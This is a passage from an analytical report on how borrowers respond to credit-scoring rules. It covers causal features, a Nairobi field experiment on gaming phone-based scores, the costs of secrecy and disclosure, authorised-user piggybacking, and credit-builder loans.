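If the insurer could observe every cause, the true causal weights would serve all its purposes. While it experiments, its predictions are less accurate, and each trial lasts until the outcomes are known. Shavit and colleagues therefore think their methods suit short-term creditworthiness better than long-term outcomes.

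### What the 2026 papers prove

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, show that a rule based only on causes can classify everyone correctly under strong assumptions. In their loan example, income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on a person's background. Suppose everyone who earns over $50,000 repays, nobody who earns under $30,000 does, and background decides the cases in between. With a cut-off of $50,000, the people in between raise their incomes, get loans and repay them.

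The cut-off stays correct even if applicants become willing to make more effort, because anyone who reaches it will repay. Birch's cut-off of 640 lacked this protection, because applicants likely to default would pay to reach it if the loans became more valuable to them. But the result holds only if everyone in the uncertain range is able and willing to earn up to $20,000 more to get a loan, which few real borrowers could do.

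When repayment is partly a matter of chance, Góis and colleagues divide the error after people respond into three parts: chance, information the model lacks, and the mismatch between old data and new behaviour. A model that uses only causal features has no mismatch, but it lacks the information in the other features. A model that uses every feature lacks less information, but its mismatch can grow without limit. This favours using only causal features as a precaution, though they don't necessarily give the lower error in a particular market. In the simulations, the best model relied on the non-causal feature when people could make little effort to change their features, and dropped it completely only when they could make a lot.

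These results also assume that the hidden background factor doesn't affect the causal features. In lending, a person's background probably affects income as well as education. If so, even the link between income and repayment in old data would be partly misleading.

Borrowers can gain from a stricter rule too, if default hurts them enough. Suppose approval is worth $400 to each borrower, and a stricter rule leads ten people who would have gamed the score and defaulted to improve and repay instead. Another ten lose $4,000 in total because they no longer get loans, but they would have defaulted on those loans. Borrowers together also spend $1,000 more on effort. They lose $5,000 in total and avoid 20 defaults, so they gain overall if each default would have cost them more than $250.

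Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that a person who changes a feature becomes as likely to repay as people who already had the new value, without separating causes from other features. With a single score, the best cut-off then lies between the one that would be best if nobody responded and the one that would be best if every response were gaming. They also prove that if the lender knows how the chance of repayment depends on the features, the data needed to find a good rule grows only in proportion to the number of features.

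For a lender that can't estimate this relationship, they recommend the cut-off designed for gaming, because it never makes more errors than the naive one. That guarantee depends on everyone giving a best response, and at Birch the strict cut-off did worse than the naive one when few applicants responded. A stricter cut-off can also leave a lender with fewer good customers without causing more errors. If every higher score at Birch reflected real improvement, cut-offs of 600 and 640 would both produce no errors, but Birch would have 400 more good customers at 600.

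In a test on FICO's home-equity credit data, the researchers' method had an error rate of 22.0%, compared with 32.5% for a method that expects only gaming and 38.9% for a standard classifier. They simulated both the borrowers' responses and the outcomes, so they assumed the improvement that a lender would need to demonstrate. Miller and colleagues showed that past data can't supply the kind of causal knowledge needed to demonstrate it.

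### Causes that a score can't use

Layoffs cause defaults, but few borrowers can prevent a layoff by trying harder, and a lender may not be able to predict one. Including job security in a score could improve its predictions, but it wouldn't encourage any useful effort, and the lender would charge people more for bad luck. Hidden causes also create the conflict in Shavit and colleagues' example, where the insurer can't get the best predictions and the fewest accidents from the same rule.

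Harris and colleagues argue that causal scores are fairer, because two people with the same causal features and the same ability to improve them get the same score. If a score gives weight to features that don't affect the outcome, one of them can score far higher just by being better at changing those features.

Competition makes dropping a predictive feature expensive. Suppose Alder learns that high card balances are only a symptom of unsteady work, stops using them and goes back to charging everyone 10%. A rival that still uses balances can then win the low-balance customers by offering them 6.8%. Alder is left with the high-balance customers and loses money on them at 10%. A lender can reduce this cost by keeping non-causal features that are hard to change, such as the length of a credit history.

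Even a true cause is useful for scoring only to the extent that the lender records it accurately. Earning more makes a borrower more likely to repay, but overstating income on an application does not. If many applicants overstated their incomes, a retrained model would underestimate how much income matters. Bechavod and colleagues exclude such deceit from their model because a false change never affects the outcome, whether or not the feature is a cause. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which extends the theory of gaming to changes that affect outcomes, describes the literature as still far from applicable in real social settings.

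Lenders can make faking harder by checking payslips and bank records. In the example with two balances, no weights could encourage people to spend less when an hour of faking added five points. If checks cut that gain to three points, equal weights would be enough to do so.

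## Do people know enough to respond, and does secrecy stop them?

People need some idea of what goes into a score to game it or to raise it honestly. Much of the theory so far assumes they know the exact formula, but most lenders keep theirs secret. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how much this secrecy matters with a field experiment in Nairobi, Kenya. They showed some people the rule that scored them and hid it from others.

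### A lending app that made no loans

In 2018 an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a small loan outstanding from an app that scores borrowers on how they use their phones. Lenders keep their scoring rules secret, but secrecy doesn't always stop people from working them out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report about a fraudster who spent several months working out one lender's rules with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

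The researchers built a similar app with the Busara Center in Nairobi, and 1,557 smartphone owners took part. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, including when people called and texted, which other apps they used and how they charged their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app instead paid weekly rewards similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time ($4.80).

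In some weeks, participants received a flat payment and used their phones as usual. In others, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers compared the two kinds of week to estimate how hard each feature is to change. They used the linear-quadratic formula from the theory of gaming, in which a feature shifts by its weight divided by its difficulty. The last column below shows the shift this formula gives for a reward of one cent.

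| Feature | Estimated difficulty | Expected weekly increase for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People also differed in their ability to game the model. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change a feature as someone at the 10th. Participants who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the variation came from things the researchers couldn't observe. In Frankel and Kartik's theory, this kind of uneven gaming is a reason to use smaller weights.

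The researchers then built two scoring rules for each of several personal characteristics, including income, performance on an intelligence test and marital status. They fitted the standard rule to ordinary behaviour and the adjusted rule to the behaviour they expected once people responded. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the penalty for sent texts to 0.11 cents, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate.

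### What disclosure cost

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, high earners. A random group saw only this offer. Another group also saw the full formula and a calculator that showed how much they would be paid for any number of calls and texts.

The researchers measured the gap between what a rule paid each person and what it would have paid if the app had known that person's true characteristic. Across all the characteristics, the typical gap (the root mean squared error) was:

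| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use but hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule in use and disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The adjusted rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule, so the adjustment removed more than half of the increase in error from disclosure. The adjusted rule's own error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when hidden. Björkegren and colleagues believe this was the first real-world use of a rule designed to account for gaming.

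Hiding the rule kept people from gaming it effectively. Across all the hidden rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When people could see the rule, 75% went in the rewarded direction. In the income challenge, the standard rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts, but people who couldn't see it made about five fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts on average. Most of these individual estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from chance, but there is little sign that people guessed the rules correctly.

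A lender that cared only about accuracy would therefore have kept the standard rule secret, because its error when hidden ($3.78) was lower than the adjusted rule's error when disclosed ($4.13). But each challenge lasted less than a week, and no one was given a hidden challenge after seeing the formula for the same characteristic. Real borrowers apply again and share what they learn with friends, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months rather than days.

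The experiment was also an easier test of the theory than a loan market in some ways and a harder one in others. Every rule used at most three features, so that people could read it on a small screen. The features explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. The researchers favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed clearly, which probably made the adjusted rule's advantage larger than it would usually be. Making phone calls for a week could not turn anyone into a high earner, so every successful response was gaming. By contrast, a borrower who learns what a credit score rewards might pay down a debt and become a better risk.

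The theory also overestimated the damage from disclosing the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Jagadeesan and colleagues had warned that assuming perfect best responses makes a designer too cautious, and here people with the exact formula and a calculator did much less harm than predicted. For the adjusted rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. A rule can apparently work well without an accurate forecast of gaming, as long as it avoids the features that are easiest to game.

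A result in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) makes the 23% less certain. The appendix repeats the comparison using only people whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in the rule. In this group, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, so secrecy did not reduce it. The difference is too small to show that disclosure helped, given the hidden figure's standard error of $0.45. The adjusted rule still had the lower error in both conditions.

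Few lenders would run months of experiments to find out how easily people can change each feature. As a cheaper option, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the measured difficulties. Yet in a simulation, a rule for income based on the predictions had an error of $3.64 when disclosed, compared with $3.88 for a standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment. The predictions made almost no difference to the rule for intelligence.

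### Responding to a guess

People who don't know a rule may still act on their guess about it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants on how people present themselves when they think an AI is judging them. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive than those who expected a person. They thought an AI would give more weight to analytical ability, although nobody had told them so.

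In another study, people who described themselves without being assessed scored 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 under human assessment and 5.85 under AI assessment. People adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more for the AI. If an employer had accepted only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. That probably overstates the effect, because people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice, so some would have passed 6 on a second attempt even with the same assessor.

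Goergen and colleagues also removed the effect by changing what people believed. They asked some participants to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants ranked their analytical qualities slightly lower than people assessed by a human did. The reward and the task were the same for everyone, so the difference came from what participants believed about their assessor.

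The researchers also surveyed 1,421 real job applicants who had just played a recruitment company's assessment games. The company hadn't said who or what was judging them, but most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly said they had adapted their behaviour slightly more. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, says the company's software doesn't use AI, so some applicants may have been trying to please an AI that wasn't assessing them.

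None of these studies involved credit, and describing oneself as analytical takes no money or effort, unlike lowering a card balance. The findings apply most directly to what applicants tell a lender about themselves, such as the purpose of a loan or their answers to a personality questionnaire. In Kenya people's guesses pointed in no consistent direction, but in these studies most people made the same guess. The effect was stronger among younger people and faded at about 62, so subtracting the same amount from everyone's score would penalise older applicants.

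There is some evidence that people guess how real credit scores work. Sixth Tone's *How Factory Workers Turn the Tables on China’s Big Online Lenders* draws on interviews with young migrant workers in Shenzhen in 2017 and 2018. Many tracked their Sesame Credit score, which the payment app Alipay uses to set borrowing limits and other benefits. A 22-year-old whom the researcher calls Jiwei had decided that the formula was "If you use it, it grows". He paid for colleagues' online shopping on his own credit, topped up his parents' phones and put workplace expenses through his account. He said this raised his borrowing limits, which he wanted so that he could lend more of his salary to friends.

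If Jiwei was right, the score counted his colleagues' spending as his. The tactic could have made him a worse risk, because he would owe the money if a colleague didn't pay him back. But he complained that his score hadn't moved for three months, and he had no way to find out why. These few interviews show that people with little money and no access to the formula may put a lot of effort into guessing how it works, but not how common such tactics are or whether they succeed.

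### Telling people their score

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) found that telling people their scores can change whether they repay, even if the lender keeps its formula secret. In the experiment, an investor could keep 10 units of money, worth 10 US cents each, or hand them to a borrower, who then received 30 and could return any amount, including nothing. All 566 participants in the main experiment played the borrower. A machine-learning model used their answers to an earlier questionnaire to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off.

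Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. In the main comparison, borrowers learned that the investor had seen the model's prediction before deciding. Before learning their own prediction, they stated how much they would return if it was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable. They chose an average of 13.45 units for a favourable prediction and 9.13 for an unfavourable one, and the lower amount left the investor with a loss.

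The change came mainly from people whose predictions were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate who was inclined to return favours. People with that inclination returned 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 after an unfavourable one. People without it returned 9.41 units without a prediction and 12.46 after a favourable one. Correct predictions made no clear difference to either group.

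Borrowers' expectations seem to explain much of this. After an unfavourable prediction, borrowers thought an investor who invested anyway expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest people used the investor's apparent indifference as an excuse to keep more. Borrowers returned more, 10.45 units, when they knew the investor hadn't seen the unfavourable prediction.

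If this happened at Alder, the lender that prices loans by score, its decisions would affect defaults in another way besides the interest rate. A customer who sees a score of 600 and gets the loan anyway may conclude that Alder has already allowed for a default. People whom the model had wrongly scored too low would then repay less, making their scores look accurate. But borrowers in the experiment could keep at most $3, and faced no penalty for keeping all of it. Someone with a real loan has to think about debt collectors and future credit, so the effect is probably smaller.

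### When hiding a rule backfires

Theory gives lenders a further reason to be careful about secrecy: people's wrong guesses can hurt the lender too. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), study applicants who try to learn a hidden rule from examples. They define the price of opacity as

error when the rule is hidden − error when the rule is public,

and prove a condition under which it is positive, so that the lender does better by publishing.

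At the lender Birch, for example, good risks score 600 or above, and each applicant will pay to gain up to 40 points. Suppose Birch hides its cut-off and everyone guesses that it is 620.

| Cut-off that Birch uses | Mistakes if Birch publishes it | Mistakes if everyone guesses 620 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 bad risks approved | 200 bad risks approved |
| 640 | None | 400 good risks refused |

Secrecy halves Birch's mistakes when the cut-off is 600, because bad risks between 560 and 580 think it is out of reach and don't try. Secrecy makes the results much worse when the cut-off is 640, which works only if good risks who start between 600 and 640 know they must reach 640. If they aim for 620, or think they have already passed, Birch refuses them all. Even if Birch knew about applicants' wrong guess, no hidden cut-off would bring its mistakes below 200.

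A lender that wants to keep its rule secret should therefore not use a strict cut-off designed for people who know the rule. The adjusted rules in Kenya, which put less weight on features that are easy to game, didn't have this problem. They reduced accuracy by only eight cents when nobody had a reason to game, and not at all when the rule was hidden. A lender unsure how much people know would be safer changing its weights than raising its cut-off.

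Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a lender that is still learning its rule. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the lender can update the rule after each of them. They can't see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, as students often know last year's admission cut-off. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules,

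estimated rule at time *t* = (*h*ₜ₋₁ + γ*h*ₜ₋₂ + γ²*h*ₜ₋₃ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …),

where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the most recent rule and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how long people's memories are. Shao and colleagues compare the most mistakes the lender could make here with the most it could make if it published each rule. Depending on the case, hiding the rule can multiply that worst-case number by

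1/(1 − γ), or by *k*.

If γ is 0.9, for example, 1/(1 − γ) is 10. Applicants then forget old rules slowly and keep responding to a version that the lender has already corrected. The number *k* is the largest number of different original files that people could change into the same file.

The *k* appears because secrecy also hides information from the lender. When the rule is public, applicants who can't reach approval have no reason to change anything, so the lender can learn from the unaltered files of the people it refuses. When applicants have to guess the rule, some change their files and are refused anyway. The lender then can't tell which of up to *k* original files a refused applicant started with.

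These are worst cases, and Shao and colleagues consider only lenders that don't randomise, in settings where some rule would classify everyone correctly. A lender that already had that rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, with or without secrecy. Secrecy is dangerous when a lender changes its rule while people are still responding to the old one, as it does when it retrains its model.

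Uncertainty can also help the lender. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people who dislike risk will put less effort into gaming the score when they aren't sure it will work. But uncertainty also discourages honest effort, such as taking a driving course to earn a discount.

### What lenders have to disclose

The law often limits lenders' choice about how much to disclose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained in case C-203/22 how this right applies to credit scores. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer as not creditworthy.

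The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how changes in their personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

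A European lender can therefore keep its formula private, but its explanations may reveal much of it. If Birch tells a refused applicant with a score of 610 that 640 would have been enough, it discloses its entire rule. With a model that uses hundreds of features, each answer reveals only one combination that would have passed. Anyone who collected enough answers could start to work out the rest, though most applicants will see only their own.

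In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or to say that the applicant can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. An insurer that charges more because of something in a credit report must tell the customer. None of these notices has to include the weight of each factor or how much the applicant would have to change it.

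An American borrower therefore knows more than the Kenyans who saw only an offer, and less than those who had the formula and a calculator. A notice might list high card balances, and FICO publishes rough weights for the features in its score. With that information, a borrower can avoid moving in the wrong direction but can't aim for an exact cut-off. Björkegren and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so we can't tell from their 23% figure how much this kind of partial disclosure costs a lender.

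### Advice from language models

Applicants can now also ask a chatbot how to raise their score. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared such advice with the best responses that theory predicts. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loan applications, hiring and law school admissions. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a description of each person's situation, but not the scoring rule, and had the models decide how the person should divide their effort among the features. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

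The loan setting used the records of 250,000 borrowers. Simulated applicants could change five features. The researchers treated two of these, income and debt relative to income, as causes of repayment. They treated the other three, the share of available credit in use, the number of credit lines and the number of property loans, as affecting only the score. One unit of effort moved these three features two to four times as far as it moved the first two, so gaming the score was easier than becoming more likely to repay.

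Across the five settings, people who followed the advice generally raised their scores by about as much as those who followed the theory, and sometimes by more. Their real chances of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, improved by similar amounts. Advice given without the rule could beat a best response to it because applicants in the theoretical model weigh the score against the effort rather than seeking the highest possible score, and they estimate the rule with a straight-line approximation.

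The advice also spread effort more evenly across features and varied more from person to person. The even spread helps lenders, because some of the effort goes into earning more and reducing debt, not only into the features that are easiest to game. But the variation makes the effect harder to correct.

If real applicants did as well as the simulated ones, secrecy would protect lenders much less than it did in Kenya. But the simulated applicants had an easier task, because most people could guess, even without a chatbot, that a lender prefers a higher income and less debt. Few could guess that high earners in Nairobi send fewer texts, and a language model might not know either. Secrecy may therefore stay effective longer for scores based on phone use, or on the order and timing of events in a credit history, than for scores based on familiar financial facts.

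The simulated applicants also did exactly what the model told them. In Kenya, people who had the formula still moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Even with good advice, people may lack the money to pay down a card. Xie and colleagues leave a comparison with real people for later work. One way would be to repeat the hidden challenges in Nairobi, give half the participants a chatbot, and see whether those with the chatbot still guess wrong.

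## Does a higher credit score mean a better borrower?

A borrower who learns what raises a credit score may become a better risk or may only look like one. Researchers have two main ways to tell. They can compare people who raised their scores with others who have the same score. They can also run an experiment that gives a random group help or a reason to raise their scores, then check whether that group repays more often than everyone else.

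These methods can seem to give conflicting results about the same people. At Alder, the imaginary lender, 15% of customers with a score of 600 default, compared with 5% of those with a score of 700. Suppose some customers' scores rise from 600 to 700.

| What they did | Default rate afterwards | Compared with others who score 700 | Compared with their old default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gamed | 15% | 10 points higher | The same |
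| Gamed and improved | 10% | 5 points higher | 5 points lower |
| Only improved | 5% | The same | 10 points lower |

Customers in the middle row are riskier than their new score implies, but safer than they used to be. So a group that defaults more often than its scores predict may still include people who have improved. Comparing customers with the same score can also pick up adverse selection, because people who expect money trouble may be the keenest to raise their scores. An experiment avoids that problem by randomising who raises their score.

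### Card histories for sale

In the United States, a person can raise their credit score by becoming an authorised user on someone else's credit card. An authorised user may spend on the card but has no legal duty to pay the bill. The card's history appears in the user's credit file, including the years before the user joined, so a 19-year-old's file can immediately show an account opened 20 years ago.

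Credit scores count authorised-user accounts because of a rule meant to help married women. Lenders used to report many couples' joint accounts to the credit bureaus in the husband's name alone, and wives complained that they couldn't get credit. The Federal Reserve responded with Regulation B, which has applied since 1975. Under it, lenders must include a spouse who is an authorised user when they report an account. They must also consider the history of accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse, if available, when they assess an application.

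Lenders generally report all their authorised users without saying which ones are spouses. A company building a score can't tell a spouse from a nephew or a stranger, so FICO traditionally gave authorised-user accounts the same weight as any others.

Piggybacking, the purchase of authorised-user status, became a business in 2007. The customer pays a company to find a cardholder with a good credit record, who adds the customer to their card in return for part of the fee. The customer never receives the card or its number. This is pure gaming because the customer's finances don't change.

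Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much a buyer could gain. They added a card to each of 232,467 credit files from 2003. The card had been opened in March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They scored the files with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. Its scores are percentiles, so a score of 40 means that 40% of people score the same or lower.

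The extra card raised scores by 6.9 points on average. For people whose oldest account was less than two years old, scores rose from 37.9 to 60.3. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the group with the lowest scores, moved up into the next band, but only 7.9% of those with at least two delinquencies in the past two years did. Piggybacking therefore helps most when the bureaus have little information about a person, and it does much less to cover up missed payments.

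These gains weaken one suggestion from the theory of gaming. Frankel and Kartik proposed giving more weight to the length of a person's credit history if card balances are easier to manipulate, but an authorised user can get decades of history in one step.

Length of credit history may be less useful for prediction than its weight in credit scores suggests. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default. Length of history explains 15% of the variation in the credit score, but only 9% in the model's rankings. If the model is right, a score could rely less on length of history without losing much accuracy. It would then also reward piggybacking less, where someone is added to another person's older account to raise their own score.

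### Would scores work better without these accounts?

A score could also ignore authorised-user accounts. To see how this would affect the score's accuracy, Avery and colleagues refitted their model without those accounts and tested both versions on loans that people took out over the next six months. They used a standard measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of bad borrowers who score below it and the share of good borrowers who do. For example, if a cut-off excluded 75% of the people who would fall seriously behind and 18% of those who would pay on time, the gap would be 57 percentage points.

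The gap was 57.1 points with the accounts and 57.0 without them, so the accounts improved prediction slightly. They helped more for people with short histories or few accounts of their own. This makes sense if the cardholder is a husband or a parent, who may also help with the user's other bills. A good record on the shared card is then partly a sign that the user has financial support.

However, the files date from 2003 and 2004, before companies started selling access to cards, so Gamba and Hennesy would call them clean data. The test shows that a genuine authorised-user account carried a little information about the user, but not how much of that information remains once strangers can buy access to a card.

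The original reason for counting authorised-user accounts had also faded by then. Married women in the sample had an average of 16.69 accounts of their own, and married men had 16.72. By 2010, VantageScore ignored authorised-user accounts and FICO had reduced their weight.

Fitch Ratings had added to the worry about these accounts in 2007, when it reported finding them in the files of borrowers with high FICO scores who defaulted on their mortgages. That shows little on its own, since more than a third of all the files Avery and colleagues examined contained at least one such account.

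### Card histories from parents

Parents can add their children to their credit cards as authorised users, which is the service piggybacking companies sell. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison analysed 16 years of US credit data, as reported in Money (2026). About 16% of 21-year-olds are now authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010. Young adults who had been on a relative's card scored about 30 points higher than others their age. The difference ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the card.

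With their higher credit scores, authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers roughly estimate that a score 30 points higher saves $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000.

Authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who started with the same score but had earned it themselves, or five to eight more people in every 1,000. For those who had inherited long credit histories, the gap was 1.7 to 1.9 points. After a few years, authorised users' scores fell to match their real risk, but by then some already had a home or car loan on better terms.

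The inherited points overstate how safe these borrowers are, but they don't seem to be worthless. If they were, authorised users with a score of 700 would be as risky as other people with 670. On the scale used for Alder, 7% of them would default instead of 5%, a gap of two percentage points. The researchers found a gap less than half that size. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Alder's default rates are invented and a real gap would depend on the lender's customers and on how long it followed them. The smaller gap fits the idea that parents who share a card also help out when a bill is due.

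The data can't show whether having the card made anyone better or worse at handling money. To find out, someone would have to add a random group of young people to their parents' cards and follow them for years.

Bach, Campa and colleagues (2023), in *Born to Be (Sub)Prime*, also found that inherited histories raise young people's first scores. But in their data, first scores were very persistent and had lasting effects on whether people got credit, including mortgages. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scores correct themselves within a few years.

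Both could be partly true if lenders' decisions affect whether borrowers repay. A young borrower with an inflated score gets a cheaper loan, which is easier to repay, and each on-time payment adds to their credit file. Some people would then come to deserve a score they hadn't earned, while others would fall behind on payments and lose it. Perdomo and colleagues' theory allows for this, because the lender's prediction helps bring about the outcome.

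Not everyone has a relative with a good credit card record who can add them as an authorised user. In the 2003 files, 19.9% of Black people had an authorised-user account, compared with more than a third of people overall, so gaming the score was probably harder for some groups than for others, as Hu and colleagues assume.

### Borrowers who don't exist

Some credit files belong to people who don't exist. A fraudster combines real and made-up personal details into a new identity, builds a good credit record for it, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. Choosing better weights for the scoring model can't turn this kind of gaming into improvement, because there is no real borrower to improve. As with a broker who overstates a client's income, the remedy is to check the facts before scoring them.

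Losses from invented borrowers are hard to count because a lender that never discovers the fraud will record an ordinary default. Researchers who work from credit files face the same difficulty. If fraudsters use authorised-user accounts to give new identities a credit history, a few of the riskiest "young adults" in the data may not be real people. The same-score comparison would then make real young adults look like slightly worse borrowers than they are.

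### Borrowers who pay on time

Experiments give better evidence of improvement. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman describe an experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. One group received messages saying that they could look up their FICO score. That group made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores went up.

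The fall in late payments is more informative than the rise in scores. A borrower can raise a score by paying down a card just before the lender reports the balance, which doesn't help the lender. Late payments are an input to the score, but they are also close to the outcome it is meant to predict, and a payment on a student loan is hard to fake.

People could still have paid the student loan by falling behind on something else. Missing payments on another reported debt would have lowered their scores, so the rise in scores makes that less likely. But many rent payments and household bills never appear in a credit file, so neither measure would show if people had missed them. The experiment also had so many participants that it could detect effects too small to matter much to a lender.

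In Bauer and Gill's laboratory experiment, by contrast, an unfavourable prediction made people repay less. But those participants couldn't change their rating, whereas a student-loan borrower with a disappointing FICO score can raise it by paying on time.

In field experiments, warning borrowers that a credit bureau would record how they repaid cut default by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The warning made little difference to who borrowed, so most of the fall must have come from borrowers repaying loans on which they would otherwise have defaulted. If a warning only scared off people who didn't expect to repay, Alder would also see fewer defaults, but none of its customers would have changed their behaviour.

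This is a reduction in moral hazard, like the one that Karlan and Zinman produced in South Africa by promising cheaper future loans.

Authorised users are 0.5 to 0.8 points riskier than their scores imply, and the warnings changed default by several times that much. The two figures come from different borrowers and different kinds of debt, so they can't be added or subtracted. But they suggest that lenders should count the discipline that comes from keeping records as a separate benefit, because a credit record can make people repay even if the score computed from it is somewhat inflated.

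These findings don't show that all advice about raising a score makes people safer borrowers. The warnings and messages pushed people towards the one feature that is almost the same as the outcome the score predicts. Opening a new kind of account or keeping an unused old card has no such direct link to that outcome.

### Loans that exist to build a score

Credit-builder loans are a good test of that kind of advice, because people take them out to improve their credit records. The lender puts the loan into a locked savings account. The borrower pays monthly instalments and gets the money only at the end, so the lender risks very little. Apart from some savings, the borrower gains a record of on-time payments.

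Someone who makes twelve small monthly payments to raise their credit score could be gaming the score or becoming a better borrower. They may learn to budget and be less likely to default on a real loan. Or the payments may only add a good record to a thin credit file, because nearly anyone can keep up with a small bill for a year.

*The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores*, a study by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes a trial in 2014 and 2015 with 1,531 members of a Missouri credit union who were interested in such a loan. The researchers studied the loan alone and together with financial education. They used a randomised encouragement design, in which chance decided how strongly each person was encouraged to take the loan, but each person decided whether to take it. If one group takes up more loans than the other only because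 of this random encouragement, any later difference between the groups comes from the encouragement and not from the kind of person who wants a loan.

Burke, Jamison and colleagues report in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* that credit-builder loans had no effect on credit scores on average. Using a machine-learning method that searches for groups with unusual responses, they found large differences between people. The clearest difference was that people without existing instalment loans did better, while people who already had them did worse. Some in the second group fell behind on debts they already had because of the extra monthly payment.

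The people who fell behind were following ordinary advice about building credit, not trying to game the score, and following it made them worse risks. As with Alder's high-balance customers, the repayments themselves caused the harm, but the Missouri borrowers had asked for the loan in order to raise their scores.

Burke and colleagues found that credit-builder loans did not make credit scores worse at predicting who would repay, as they should have if the loans had only made people look like better borrowers. People who fell behind on other debts got lower scores, and the lower scores were warranted. This is encouraging for lenders, but the test was weak. Scores barely moved on average, so there was little inflation to detect, and the participants came from a single credit union.

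### Do scores still rank borrowers well?

Authorised-user accounts cause too little error to make the overall ranking of borrowers unreliable. If 16% of 21-year-olds are authorised users, and each is 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind than their score implies, the scores understate serious delinquencies by roughly one per 1,000 people of that age. The error would be smaller in a population where most people have long credit histories of their own.

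Most of the difference between high and low scores seems to come from people's actual payments. DeLuca, English and colleagues (2026) linked credit bureau records for the US population to census data and found large gaps in scores by race, parents' income and hometown. The gaps appear by age 25 and last for life. They come mainly from missed payments in early adulthood and are too large to be the result of a few borrowed card histories. By age 30, 62% of people from low-income families have a delinquency of 90 days or more on their credit report, compared with 20% from high-income families.

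A good overall ranking can still be wrong about particular people. *Credit Scores* finds that the credit score misclassifies a significant number of borrowers compared with the machine-learning model, especially those with low scores. Black borrowers and borrowers with low-income parents also fall behind on payments more often than others with the same score, so in that sense their scores are too high.

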